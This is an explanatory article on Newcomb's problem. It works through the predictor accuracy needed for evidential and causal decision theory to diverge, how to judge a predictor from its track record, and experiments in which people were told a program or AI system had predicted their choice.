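# How Accurate a Predictor Must Be in Newcomb-Style Decision Problems

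## Newcomb's problem and the break-even accuracy

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. A person chooses between two options after somebody has predicted the choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice. Much of the debate assumes a highly accurate predictor, which leaves open how accurate the predictor must be, and how accurate the person choosing must believe it to be, before the prediction gives anyone a reason to choose differently.

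In the version most authors now use, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already examined the chooser, and it put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The choice cannot change what is inside. The chooser knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what it predicted.

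| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. The chooser still knew about the thousand, so the reasoning is the same. In the restatement Nozick wrote for Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the predictor leaves out the million if the chooser is expected to decide at random, such as by flipping a coin. Gardner's readers had met the puzzle the year before, and Nozick reported on the first 148 letters from readers trying to solve it. Of the writers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

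### Two theories, two sums

Let M be the million, K the thousand, and R the predictor's reliability, meaning the probability that the prediction is correct given the person's choice. For now, R is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Nozick gave no number for R and described only enormous confidence in the predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses R = 0.9 in his example, as do Schmidtz and Wright.

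Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Someone who follows it treats the choice as a piece of evidence about the opaque box, and works out how much money to expect in the light of that evidence:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

On these figures a follower of EDT takes one box, and it isn't close.

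Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed one's beliefs about whatever the act cannot affect. The choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, so a follower of CDT uses the same probability q that the million is there for both options. One-boxing is then worth qM and two-boxing is worth qM + K. If q is one half, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. If q is 0.01, they are $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is, because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world.

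Dominance reasoning can mislead, as an example in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. A student argues that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that not studying is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a state that doesn't depend on what she does. With the textbook's figures, she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't, and studying is the better choice once she weights the outcomes by those chances.

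Dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of the acts, but EDT and CDT disagree about the kind of independence. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning which act the person performs does not change the probabilities of the states. CDT requires only that the act have no causal influence on the states. Whether the million is in the box is causally independent of the act but not probabilistically independent of it. Schmidtz and Wright relabel the table's columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". These states have the same probability whichever act the person chooses, but two-boxing now pays less in the first column and more in the second, so neither act dominates. Both tables describe the same boxes, and whether the dominance argument for two-boxing succeeds depends on which table a rational person should reason from.

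### The break-even reliability

EDT's answer depends on R, and the point at which it flips is easy to find. One-boxing is worth RM. Two-boxing is worth K for certain, plus M whenever the predictor has made a mistake, which comes to K + (1 − R)M. Setting the two equal gives

RM = K + (1 − R)M

2RM = M + K

R = (1 + K/M) / 2

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the break-even reliability is 0.5005, where each option has an expected value of $500,500. Any better predictor makes one-boxing the EDT choice. Even a predictor that is right only 51 percent of the time puts one-boxing $19,000 ahead ($510,000 against $491,000).

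The figure is low because M is much larger than K. Under EDT, one-boxing rather than two-boxing raises the probability of getting the million from 1 − R to R, and it gives up only K. The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to K. Neal notes that when M is just ten times K, as in some versions of the problem, the threshold rises to 0.55. If M is twice K, it is 0.75. If the two amounts are equal, EDT is indifferent even with a perfect predictor, and if M is less than K, no predictor is accurate enough to make one-boxing worthwhile.

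Many of Gardner's readers did this sum and saw no puzzle left over. Nozick noted that the figure of 0.5005 assumes utility is linear in money, at least over this range, so that the millionth dollar is worth as much to the chooser as the first. Without that assumption the threshold changes, though not by much for ordinary attitudes to money. If utility is the square root of the amount won, the break-even reliability is about 0.508. William Riker, a political scientist, had written in to suggest that one-boxers and two-boxers simply have different utility curves. That is hard to believe as a general explanation, because a follower of EDT would take both boxes against a 90 percent predictor only if a thousand dollars were worth nearly nine tenths as much to them as a million. Nozick also pointed out that people who disagree about the boxes need not disagree about ordinary gambles for the same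 sums, where a difference in utility would show up.

The predictor in the original story is nearly infallible, but Lewis (1979) called this extreme reliability inessential, because the two conceptions of rationality lead to different choices even when the chooser considers the predictive process quite poor.

### When one-boxers and two-boxers are not equally predictable

Nothing guarantees that a predictor is equally good with both kinds of people. Let a be the probability that it expected one-boxing given that the person one-boxes, and b the probability that it expected two-boxing given that the person two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth aM, and two-boxing is worth K + (1 − b)M. A follower of EDT takes one box when

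aM > K + (1 − b)M

which rearranges to

a + b − 1 > K/M

The left-hand side is the probability that a one-boxer finds the million, minus the probability that a two-boxer does. When a = b = R, the condition reduces to the earlier formula.

This version shows how little skill a predictor needs for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Suppose a predictor predicts two-boxing for nearly everyone, so that it is correct for 99 percent of two-boxers but only 2 percent of one-boxers. Then a + b − 1 is 0.01, ten times K/M, and one-boxing has an expected value of $20,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor instead predicts two-boxing for everyone, then b = 1 and a = 0, so its predictions carry no information about the choice and a + b − 1 is 0.

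The distinction also matters for reading a claim such as "the predictor is right 90 percent of the time". Schmidtz and Wright relay a warning from the philosopher Isaac Levi that the natural reading may be that 90 percent of the people *predicted* to one-box do so, whereas EDT uses the share of one-boxers whose choice was predicted. These two shares can differ widely. Suppose the predictor examines 1,000 people, expects 100 of them to one-box and 900 to two-box, and is right about 90 percent of each group. Then 90 of the 100 one-box, but so do 90 of the 900. Half of the 180 one-boxers found an empty box, so a is only 0.5, while b is about 0.99. EDT still favours one-boxing by a wide margin, but the expected values are roughly $500,000 and $13,000 instead of the $900,000 and $101,000 of the standard calculation. The confusion doesn't change EDT's recommendation here because K/M is only a thousandth,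 but it would matter much more if K were closer to M.

### Why no value of R moves causal decision theory

The CDT calculation does not include R. R could affect q, the chooser's probability that the million is there, but q cancels when the expected values of the two options are compared, so two-boxing is always ahead by K. Raising R from 0.6 to 0.99 makes a two-boxer more confident of getting only $1,000, but under CDT it gives no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

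Some theorists think the case for two-boxing must fail at R = 1, where the only possible results seem to be a million for one-boxers and a thousand for two-boxers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* answers that certainty changes nothing, because a one-boxer who is sure to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good argument for the same conclusion. In it, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for the chooser. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the chooser knows what a fully informed well-wisher would advise without having to look at the signal.

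The same textbook describes an awkward case for EDT. The predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the chooser pays £100,000. Someone who follows EDT and sees what is inside will take both boxes whatever the contents are, so refusing to pay is evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor foresaw this too, refusing is worth about £51,000 at R = 0.95 and paying is worth £850,000, so a follower of EDT pays to avoid seeing the contents.

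One-boxers reply that they end up rich. At 90 percent reliability they average $900,000, while two-boxers average about $101,000. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced. People who fly business class are also richer than people in economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them so. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, put the objection more precisely: the one-boxer compares the average payoffs of two groups of people, when the question is what each choice would pay a given individual. This seems to describe the dispute correctly, but it doesn't settle it. A more accurate predictor wouldn't settle it either, because it would only widen the gap between the groups, and the two sides disagree about whether that gap gives anyone a reason to take one box.

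Accuracy might sway a follower of CDT in one way, by making the chooser suspect that the choice influences what is in the box. The argument so far assumes the chooser is certain that it does not. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes on that assumption, but only the opaque one if they could not rule out influence. Let c be the chooser's probability that the choice determines the contents, so that one-boxing yields M and two-boxing yields K. One-boxing then gains M − K with probability c and loses K otherwise, for an expected gain of cM − K, which is positive when c exceeds one in a thousand. A long, flawless record could easily raise that much suspicion of a trapdoor or a trick. But a chooser who suspects this has changed their mind about the causal facts and is no longer facing Newcomb's problem as Nozick described it.

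### What "how accurate?" can mean

People who ask how accurate the predictor must be often mean different things. Some want to know when EDT and CDT conflict, which happens when accuracy is above 0.5005 with the standard sums, or more generally when a + b − 1 exceeds K/M. Nozick's remark that everyone would presumably take both boxes at a reliability of 0.6 was a guess about people's behaviour, and neither theory implies it.

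EDT uses the chooser's own probabilities, given everything he or she knows, so an accuracy figure that holds for past choosers may not apply to the current one. Neal therefore requires that nothing the chooser knows should change the probability of a correct prediction, given the act. In his example of how easily this condition could fail, someone told that a predictor is 90 percent accurate might reason that he or she has an unusual trait, shared by fewer than one person in ten, and that the predictor has no skill with such people. If that lowers the perceived reliability to 0.5, the EDT values become $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, and EDT agrees with CDT on taking both. It is much harder to believe that one belongs to an exceptional 0.01 percent, so very high accuracy is useful even though the break-even formula doesn't require it.

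The EDT calculations require only a correlation between an act and a state of the world, so they can apply even when there is no predictor. Nozick described such a case in Gardner's column. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also causes a leaning towards scholarly life. The man would slightly prefer to be an academic, but he becomes a professional baseball player because that choice would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's parentage was fixed long ago, and he used the case to argue that correlation alone cannot defeat dominance. But he added that a clear case doesn't decide an unclear one unless somebody can also explain why the unclear one is less clear.

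The difference may be that Newcomb's predictor worked out what the chooser would do and acted on the result, which the gene did not do. EDT and CDT don't need this distinction, because EDT counts both correlations and CDT ignores both. Functional decision theory (FDT) does need it. An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed, so it has to know which correlations come from such a computation.

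## A predictor known only by its record

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the chooser does not know how the predictor works and trusts it only because it has been right before. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a being that had often predicted the chooser's own decisions and, as far as the chooser knew, had never been wrong about them. It had also often correctly predicted what other people, many of them similar to the chooser, did when they faced the two boxes. Nozick did not say how many predictions the being had made. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence from another galaxy called Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

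These records describe other people, or other decisions by the same person, while EDT requires the chooser's *perceived reliability*, the probability that the prediction is correct in his or her own case. A side bet is a good way to elicit that probability. In *Letter to David Lewis*, sent in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) thought that taking both boxes was the only rational choice, but that anyone who had just done so should bet on having missed the million, and anyone who had taken one box should bet on having won it. He didn't think this was a reason to take one box, because "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". So a committed two-boxer can consider the predictor very reliable, and people who disagree about how many boxes to take can still agree on what odds a given record supports.

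### Overall accuracy and accuracy for each choice

Overall accuracy, the share of past predictions that were correct, can be a worthless summary of a predictor's record. Suppose 100 people have faced the boxes, 95 of them took both, and the stranger predicted two-boxing every time. The stranger was right 95 percent of the time without knowing anything about any of them. The opaque box was empty for all 100 people, so the 95 got $1,000 each and the other five got nothing.

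EDT's recommendation depends instead on whether a + b − 1 exceeds one in a thousand, where a and b are the stranger's success rates with one-boxers and with two-boxers. The table compares three imaginary strangers who have faced the same 100 people.

| How the stranger did | Overall accuracy | a | b | a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted two-boxing for everyone | 95% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Was right about 76 of the 95 two-boxers and 4 of the 5 one-boxers | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
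| Tossed a coin and was right about half of each group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the stranger with 80 percent accuracy made predictions that were correlated with what people did. If we take those rates at face value, the expected value under EDT is $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. EDT recommends two-boxing against the stranger with 95 percent accuracy, as it does against the coin.

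Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, used this distinction to object to the whole puzzle. According to Neal, Levi interpreted the predictor's high accuracy as overall accuracy. When far more people make one choice than the other, a predictor can have high overall accuracy and almost any accuracy for people who make the less common choice. We cannot apply EDT without knowing that second accuracy, so Levi concluded that the problem as described has no determinate solution.

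Stalnaker had run into the same ambiguity when he first heard the puzzle. In a 2018 recollection that Neal quotes, he says he thought two-boxing was obviously right and saw no mystery in a predictor with 90 percent accuracy, since nearly everyone would take both boxes and it could predict two-boxing every time. He admits that he was wrong about the facts. Of the readers of Gardner's column who chose one of the two options, about 71 percent chose one box, so always predicting two-boxing would have been right for only about 29 percent. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* gives the results of a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent favoured two boxes and 31.2 percent one box, so always predicting two-boxing would be right for about 56 percent of those who favoured either option.

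Neal replies to Levi that the problem is naturally read as stipulating the reliability for each choice separately, however many people make it. R then measures the predictor's skill, whereas overall accuracy also depends on the mix of choices people made. This reply seems right for the thought experiment, whose author can stipulate anything. But it doesn't help someone who has met a stranger with a list of successes, because nobody has stipulated the reliability to that person. They have to ask what the people on the list chose and how often the stranger was right about each group. Yudkowsky's version partly answers this by reporting the outcomes separately for people who took both boxes and people who took one, though it doesn't give the size of either group.

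### From a record to a probability

The size of each group matters because a perfect score over three cases is much weaker evidence than a perfect score over three thousand. The *rule of succession* is the simplest way to allow for this. The chooser starts by treating every possible value of b, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the stranger has then been right about s of n two-boxers, the probability that it will be right about the next one is

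(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from the properties of the Beta distributions, a family of probability distributions. Neal uses them for a related purpose, to represent a person's uncertainty about how many people in a group would one-box. Beta(x, y) has a mean of x/(x + y). The chooser starts with Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, then adds one to x for each success and one to y for each failure. After s successes in n attempts, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and its mean is the formula above. The chooser can calculate a in the same way from the one-boxers. This assumes that the present case is like the past ones, and whether a frequency among other people applies to a particular person is a hard question.

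Suppose that 1,000 people have faced the boxes, that 990 took both and 10 took one, and that the stranger was right about every one of them. Then

b = 991/992, or about 0.999

a = 11/12, or about 0.917

EDT values one-boxing at about $917,000 and two-boxing at about $2,000, so it recommends one-boxing. The chooser is much less sure about a than about b, but the prizes are so unequal that this doesn't change the recommendation.

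Suppose instead that all 1,000 people took both boxes, and that the stranger was again right every time. The rule gives b = 1001/1002. There have been no one-boxers, so a stays at its prior mean of one half. Then a + b − 1 is about 0.499, and EDT recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $500,000 against about $2,000 for two-boxing. But the record contains no evidence that the stranger has ever put a million dollars in a box. The $500,000 comes entirely from assuming that every value of a was equally likely to begin with and that the stranger's successes with two-boxers have no bearing on a.

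The second half of that assumption is hard to defend. A stranger who always predicts two-boxing would produce exactly this record, but the uniform prior gives zero probability to a = 0. Suppose the chooser starts by giving a 50 percent probability to each of two hypotheses, that the stranger always predicts two-boxing and that it is 99 percent reliable with both kinds of people. Under the first hypothesis, 1,000 successes out of 1,000 are certain. Under the second, their probability is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. After seeing the record, the chooser should therefore favour the first hypothesis by about 23,000 to 1 and take both boxes, even under EDT.

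But if the skilled predictor in the comparison is 99.9 percent reliable, the odds after the same record are less than 3 to 1, and EDT recommends one-boxing again. A record of a thousand two-boxers isn't enough to determine which of these comparisons is right. A single one-boxer who found the million would be far more informative, because a stranger who always predicts two-boxing could not have produced that result.

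The same question applies to Yudkowsky's 100 observed successes. If 50 people took each option, the rule of succession gives a = b = 51/52, or about 0.98. If 99 people took both boxes and one person took only the opaque box, b is 100/101 and a is 2/3. EDT still favours one-boxing in the second case, with an expected payoff of about $667,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing, but the $667,000 figure depends heavily on one person's experience and on the prior.

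### Doubt about whether the stranger can predict at all

So far the chooser has been unsure how good the stranger is. The chooser may also suspect that the stranger has no ability whatever. Let c now stand for the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that the stranger predicts with reliability R. Otherwise the stranger is at chance, and right half the time. The perceived reliability is then

cR + (1 − c)/2

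Putting this into the break-even formula shows that EDT recommends one-boxing when

c(2R − 1) > K/M

If R is 0.99 and the prizes are standard, c only has to exceed 0.00102. So a follower of EDT who is 99.8 percent sure that the stranger is a fraud or a crank should still not take the thousand dollars.

Some people will take this low threshold as a reason to reject EDT, and it is far from Nozick's description, in which the chooser is almost certain that the prediction will be correct. But most of the strangeness comes from the relative sizes of the prizes. A person who values money linearly should pay up to $1,000 for a lottery ticket with a one in a thousand chance of a million dollars, and nobody regards that as a paradox. A follower of EDT treats the thousand dollars in the transparent box as the price of such a ticket. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller, c would have to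 exceed about 10 percent, and if it were only twice as large, 51 percent. The low threshold gives two-boxers no new argument, because they object to treating the choice as the purchase of a ticket at all and would object just as much if c were 1.

It does cause a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to follow EDT. Few people could say whether their credence in a stranger's powers is 0.05 percent or 0.2 percent, and the recommendation is different in the two cases. At this level the chooser also has to consider other unlikely stories. Perhaps the stranger is an excellent predictor who lied about the rules, and puts the million in the box for people who will take both. If the chooser gives that story a credence of d, with the same reliability, the condition becomes

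(c − d)(2R − 1) > K/M

With no record, it's hard to say that c is larger than d by a tenth of a percentage point. Even a short record in which one-boxers found the million and two-boxers did not would separate the two credences.

How far a record should raise c depends on what else could explain the record. Luck is easy to rule out if the record is long enough. A stranger who guesses by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten predictions right in a row, so a perfect record of ten is weak evidence if a thousand strangers have tried and the chooser hears only about the one who succeeded. The chance of getting 100 right in a row is less than 1 in 10^30, and no plausible number of strangers could account for that.

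Fraud is different, because a competent fraud can produce a record of any length. The LessWrong post *Is Omega Impossible?* calls 100 correct predictions out of 100 "PATHETIC evidence" that Omega is no con man. Magicians regularly make a signed card turn up inside a sealed envelope, and their audiences don't conclude that the magician foresaw the future. If Omega were right only 75 percent of the time, the post's writer would still suspect a clever con man, one who pretended to have limits in order to look real.

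This is a good objection to the idea that a long enough record must eventually convince anybody. Suppose the chooser initially thinks that frauds outnumber genuine predictors by 100 to 1, and that both are equally likely to have a flawless record. Then a flawless record leaves the odds at 100 to 1, and another thousand successes don't change them. But the objection weakens the case for one-boxing under EDT less. Odds of 100 to 1 put c at about 1 percent, which is ten times what EDT requires with the standard prizes. EDT would recommend taking both boxes only if the odds reached nearly 1,000 to 1.

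The choice also depends on what kind of fraud the chooser suspects. The LessWrong contributor would take one box because he suspects a mechanism that slips the million in or out after the choice, and a follower of CDT who shared that suspicion would do the same. Anyone who instead suspects that a con man invented the whole record and never puts money in the opaque box has a reason to take both boxes.

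Others in the discussion replied that these doubts are irrelevant because the thought experiment stipulates that Omega is honest and reliable. Neal makes the same stipulation in his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, which require the chooser to have strong enough evidence to ignore the possibility of being mistaken about the set-up or about R. That is reasonable in a test case for decision theories. The stipulation also matters less than one might expect, since a chooser who is only 50 percent sure that a 99 percent reliable predictor is genuine would still perceive its reliability as about 0.75, and EDT and CDT still disagree at that level.

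Neal's account of how somebody could set up a real Newcomb problem even involves fraud. His predictor needs to know how people behave when they believe in its accuracy, but it can't become accurate until it has watched them. He suggests that it could fake a record at first, for example by bribing people to say they had taken part and been predicted correctly. It might have to keep faking evidence for the first participants in the real experiment, but later ones could rely on a record of true predictions. An early participant would hear much the same testimony as a late one. If both believed it, the predictor's perceived reliability would be the same for each, and so would EDT's recommendation, although only the late participant would be facing a predictor with any skill.

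### How long the record has to be

A scientist who wanted to know whether the stranger had any skill would probably run a significance test. This asks how often a predictor with no skill would do at least as well as the stranger did. By the usual convention, the result is significant if chance alone would produce a departure that large less than 5 percent of the time. For a stranger whose success rate is p, the number of predictions at which the rate just becomes significantly different from one half is roughly

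(0.98 / (p − 0.5))²

At the break-even reliability of 0.5005, that comes to about 3.8 million predictions. If the stranger is right 55 percent of the time, 384 are enough, and if the stranger is never wrong, six are enough. The first two figures are low, because a stranger with the stated reliability would reach significance in only about half of all records of that length. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the skill, the scientist would need about twice as many predictions.

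A chooser can have good grounds for one-boxing at 0.5005 even if the predictor's record fails the significance test, because the test and the chooser have different purposes. The 5 percent convention protects against claiming to have found a skill that doesn't exist. A scientist can withhold judgement and collect more data, but the chooser must take one box or two, and should use the best available probability even if it rests on a handful of cases. The two possible errors also differ greatly in size. A follower of EDT gives up $1,000 by taking one box from a stranger with no skill, but can expect, by the standards of EDT, to lose hundreds of thousands by taking both from a skilled predictor.

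Suppose the stranger has been right about 55 people out of 100, with about the same success rate for one-boxers and two-boxers. A fair coin would do at least that well 18 percent of the time, so the record would not meet the usual journal standard for evidence of skill. The rule of succession gives a perceived reliability of 56/102, or about 0.549. The expected value under EDT is then about $549,000 for one-boxing and $452,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing even on this weak record.

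This result depends on the uniform prior, though, which treats a reliability of 0.9 as no less likely than one close to 0.5, whereas most people would say that a stranger off the street is almost certainly guessing. Suppose a chooser begins 99 percent sure that the stranger is exactly at chance and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over every possible reliability. After the same 55 successes, this chooser puts the stranger's reliability at about 0.5001, just below the break-even figure, so EDT recommends both boxes. The 55 successes count slightly in favour of guessing, because a coin is about five times as likely to produce exactly that score as a stranger whose reliability could be anything. EDT would recommend one box only if the chooser had started at least about 5 percent confident that the stranger was not guessing. The chooser doesn't have to wait for significance, but when the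 record is weak, the decision depends largely on the chooser's initial opinion.

The significance test should also check whether a + b − 1 is greater than zero, rather than whether overall accuracy exceeds one half. A stranger who predicts two-boxing for everyone and is right about 95 people out of 100 would score nine standard errors above one half, even though a + b − 1 is zero. To test a + b − 1, the scientist needs a record with enough one-boxers and two-boxers. If half the people take one box, detecting the break-even difference of 0.001 takes about 3.8 million cases, as before. If only one person in a hundred does, and the stranger predicts each option about half the time, it takes about 97 million.

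### How the stranger arrives at the predictions

Two predictors with identical records can still give a follower of EDT different reasons for taking one box or both. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a predictor that asks people what they are going to do and believes them. It would do better than chance because some people are honest. The participant added that the best response to it is to lie and then take both boxes.

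Suppose this predictor has questioned 500 people who went on to one-box and 500 who went on to two-box, and that 450 in each group told the truth. Both a and b are 0.9, so the record looks like that of the predictor in the standard calculation. The 50 two-boxers who lied each collected $1,001,000. A chooser who knows the method and remembers their answer knows that the million is there if they said "one box" and absent if they said "two boxes". The act gives the chooser no further evidence about the contents. The remembered answer *screens off* the correlation between the act and the prediction, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

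A person who sincerely said "one box" and is now having second thoughts has as good a reason to take both boxes as someone who lied. The 90 percent record still accurately describes the 1,000 people, but it no longer gives this person's perceived reliability, because he or she knows the answer that determined the prediction. The interview answer does matter under CDT, since it causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. A follower of CDT who understands the method will therefore say "one box" at the interview and take both boxes afterwards.

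Elsewhere in the same discussion, one participant thought he could reliably predict that Yudkowsky would one-box, just from reading his published writing on the subject. A second replied that if Yudkowsky knew this was the basis of the prediction, he should take both boxes, because his published opinions would screen off his choice. The first answered that the same must then be true of Omega, since a reliable predictor that doesn't use magic must have good evidence.

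That answer leaves out the difference between knowing that the predictor has evidence and knowing what the evidence is. Yudkowsky can look up his own essays and work out what a reader would predict. A chooser who knows only Omega's record knows that Omega had evidence for one choice or the other, but not which, so the choice is still evidence about the prediction. A follower of EDT who doesn't know the method therefore still has a reason to one-box, but could lose it by learning about the method.

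A later comment in the exchange proposed asking whether the predictor's model of the chooser is close enough to end up making the same choice as the chooser. A record alone is weak evidence of this, because most of the people in it may have gone with their first inclination, which many methods could detect. The record may not include anyone who thought about the problem for a week and then changed their mind. If Omega has been right 1,000 times and is then wrong about one such person, its accuracy falls only to 99.9 percent.

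## Experiments: people told they had been predicted, and machines that predict them

Psychologists can study Newcomb-style choices without a real Omega by telling volunteers that something has predicted their choice and seeing what they do. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports one such experiment, which Neal describes in detail. The 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, games in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. They then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their preference in one last problem.

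According to the instructions, Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Participants also read that, so far, 92 percent of the people who chose only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who chose both boxes. They told the experimenter which option they preferred before pressing a key to see the result, supposedly so that the program couldn't change its prediction. Of the 40 participants, 65 percent took only Box B.

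This record gives a separate success rate for each choice, which is what an EDT calculation uses. With a = 0.92 and b = 0.83, a + b − 1 is 0.75, while K/M is only 20/250, or 0.08. A participant who believed the figures could expect 230 points from one box and 62.5 from both. With equal accuracy for both choices, the break-even reliability under EDT for these prizes is 0.54, and both stated rates were far higher.

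### A program that did not exist

There was no program at MIT, and the record was invented. But Shafir and Tversky later looked for a rule that could have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. The rule they reported would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers, also well above the break-even figure.

Neal warns that the 70 percent success rate probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 responses on which they scored it. That rate means 28 correct guesses out of 40, and random guessing would get at least that many about once in 120 attempts. Several dozen earlier answers, taken singly or in pairs, supply hundreds of possible rules, so a researcher who tried them all could easily find one this accurate by luck. Only a test on new participants would show whether the rule predicts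 better than chance. Neal still thinks it plausible that further rounds of such work would have produced a real predictor with a reliability well above one half.

He has other reasons for denying that the participants faced a true Newcomb problem. The stakes were around a dollar, so people may have cared more about seeming clever or finishing than about the money. With so little at stake, they also had little reason to question the program's record. The whole session, including all the earlier questions, took about 40 minutes, which left little time to deliberate. The results also don't show whether participants thought the record applied to them in particular. Neal regards the difference between 92 and 83 percent as a minor flaw, since both figures are high.

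The philosopher Arif Ahmed doubts the experiment for a different reason. He suggests that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, a participant who knew his own inclination would have no evidential reason to take one box. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little sign that participants believed this about the program.

Shafir and Tversky thought that people reason differently while an outcome is uncertain. In their Prisoner's Dilemmas, some people cooperated when they did not know the other player's move, but would have refused if they had known it, whichever move it was. Similarly, someone might take one box without knowing its contents, but take both if they knew the million was there, and also if they knew it wasn't. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence what has already happened, though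 they don't believe they can.

On this account, one-boxing depends on the chooser's ignorance of the contents, and a highly accurate predictor may not be necessary. But ignorance does not seem to be enough by itself. In later experiments, people took one box less often when a random device had filled it, even though they knew no more about the contents.

### One perfect record and two opposite majorities

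*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments with the same predictor and opposite results. Participants imagined a game show whose host offered them $1,000. A machine had already predicted whether they would take the money, and had transferred $1 million to their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. The machine had made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing.

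In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8 percent) refused the thousand. In the second, only 31 of 92 (33.7 percent) did, although the predictor's record and the prizes were the same. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected information about contestants before they arrived. Its comprehension questions covered all four combinations of choice and prediction, while those in the first version covered only the two in which the machine was right. The two experiments also used different recruitment sites.

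The experimenters suspect that the questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where their program got its information and most of their participants still took one box. A question about what happens when the machine is wrong reminds people that the money is already either in the account or not. People who never think about those cases may treat a very strong correlation as causal. This is a reasonable guess, but the two experiments changed three things at once and can't confirm it. The experimenters also excluded about 71 percent of recruits in each experiment for failing comprehension questions or attention checks, so both results come from an unusually careful minority.

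Another question in these experiments gives some indication of whether participants believed the record. The experimenters asked them to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember their choice, and to say which one they would prefer to learn they had made. Anyone who thinks the machine is reliable should hope to have refused the thousand, because refusing it would be a sign of being a millionaire. This holds for followers of CDT too, just as Stalnaker's two-boxer should bet on having missed the million. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the thousand said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it.

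Perhaps these people did not apply two million successes to their own case. They may also have misread the question as asking whether they stood by their choice, which would explain why most people in both experiments gave the answer that matched it. If so, the answers are weak evidence of how reliable they thought the predictor was. A side bet with real money would have been a better test.

In an even smaller study in 1979, MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of 19 people would take one box, but it was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice could not affect the earlier prediction.

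### An AI predictor with no stated accuracy

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, left out the predictor's record. They ran four online studies with 1,305 people, and in the two main ones participants played once for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly. Others read that a random device had determined what was in it. There was no actual prediction in either case.

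In the first study, which had 100 people in each group, 41 percent took one box with the AI, against 26 percent with a random wheel. In the second, which had 601 people, 45.0 percent took one box with the AI and 15.3 percent with a random generator. Some participants in the second study also chatted with a language model instructed to make them feel understood and predicted. Of these, 42.0 percent took one box, so the conversation made no detectable difference.

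Since EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes when a random device has filled them, the one-boxers in the random groups must have misunderstood the task or wanted something other than the most money. The same is probably true of some one-boxers in the AI groups. A few explained that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict. If they took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict two-boxing, they should have expected the box to be empty. Others reasoned as EDT recommends, including one who gave up the safe dollar because they assumed that the AI was highly accurate. The difference in one-boxing between the AI and random groups, about 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second, is therefore a better measure of the predictor's influence than the raw rate of one-boxing.

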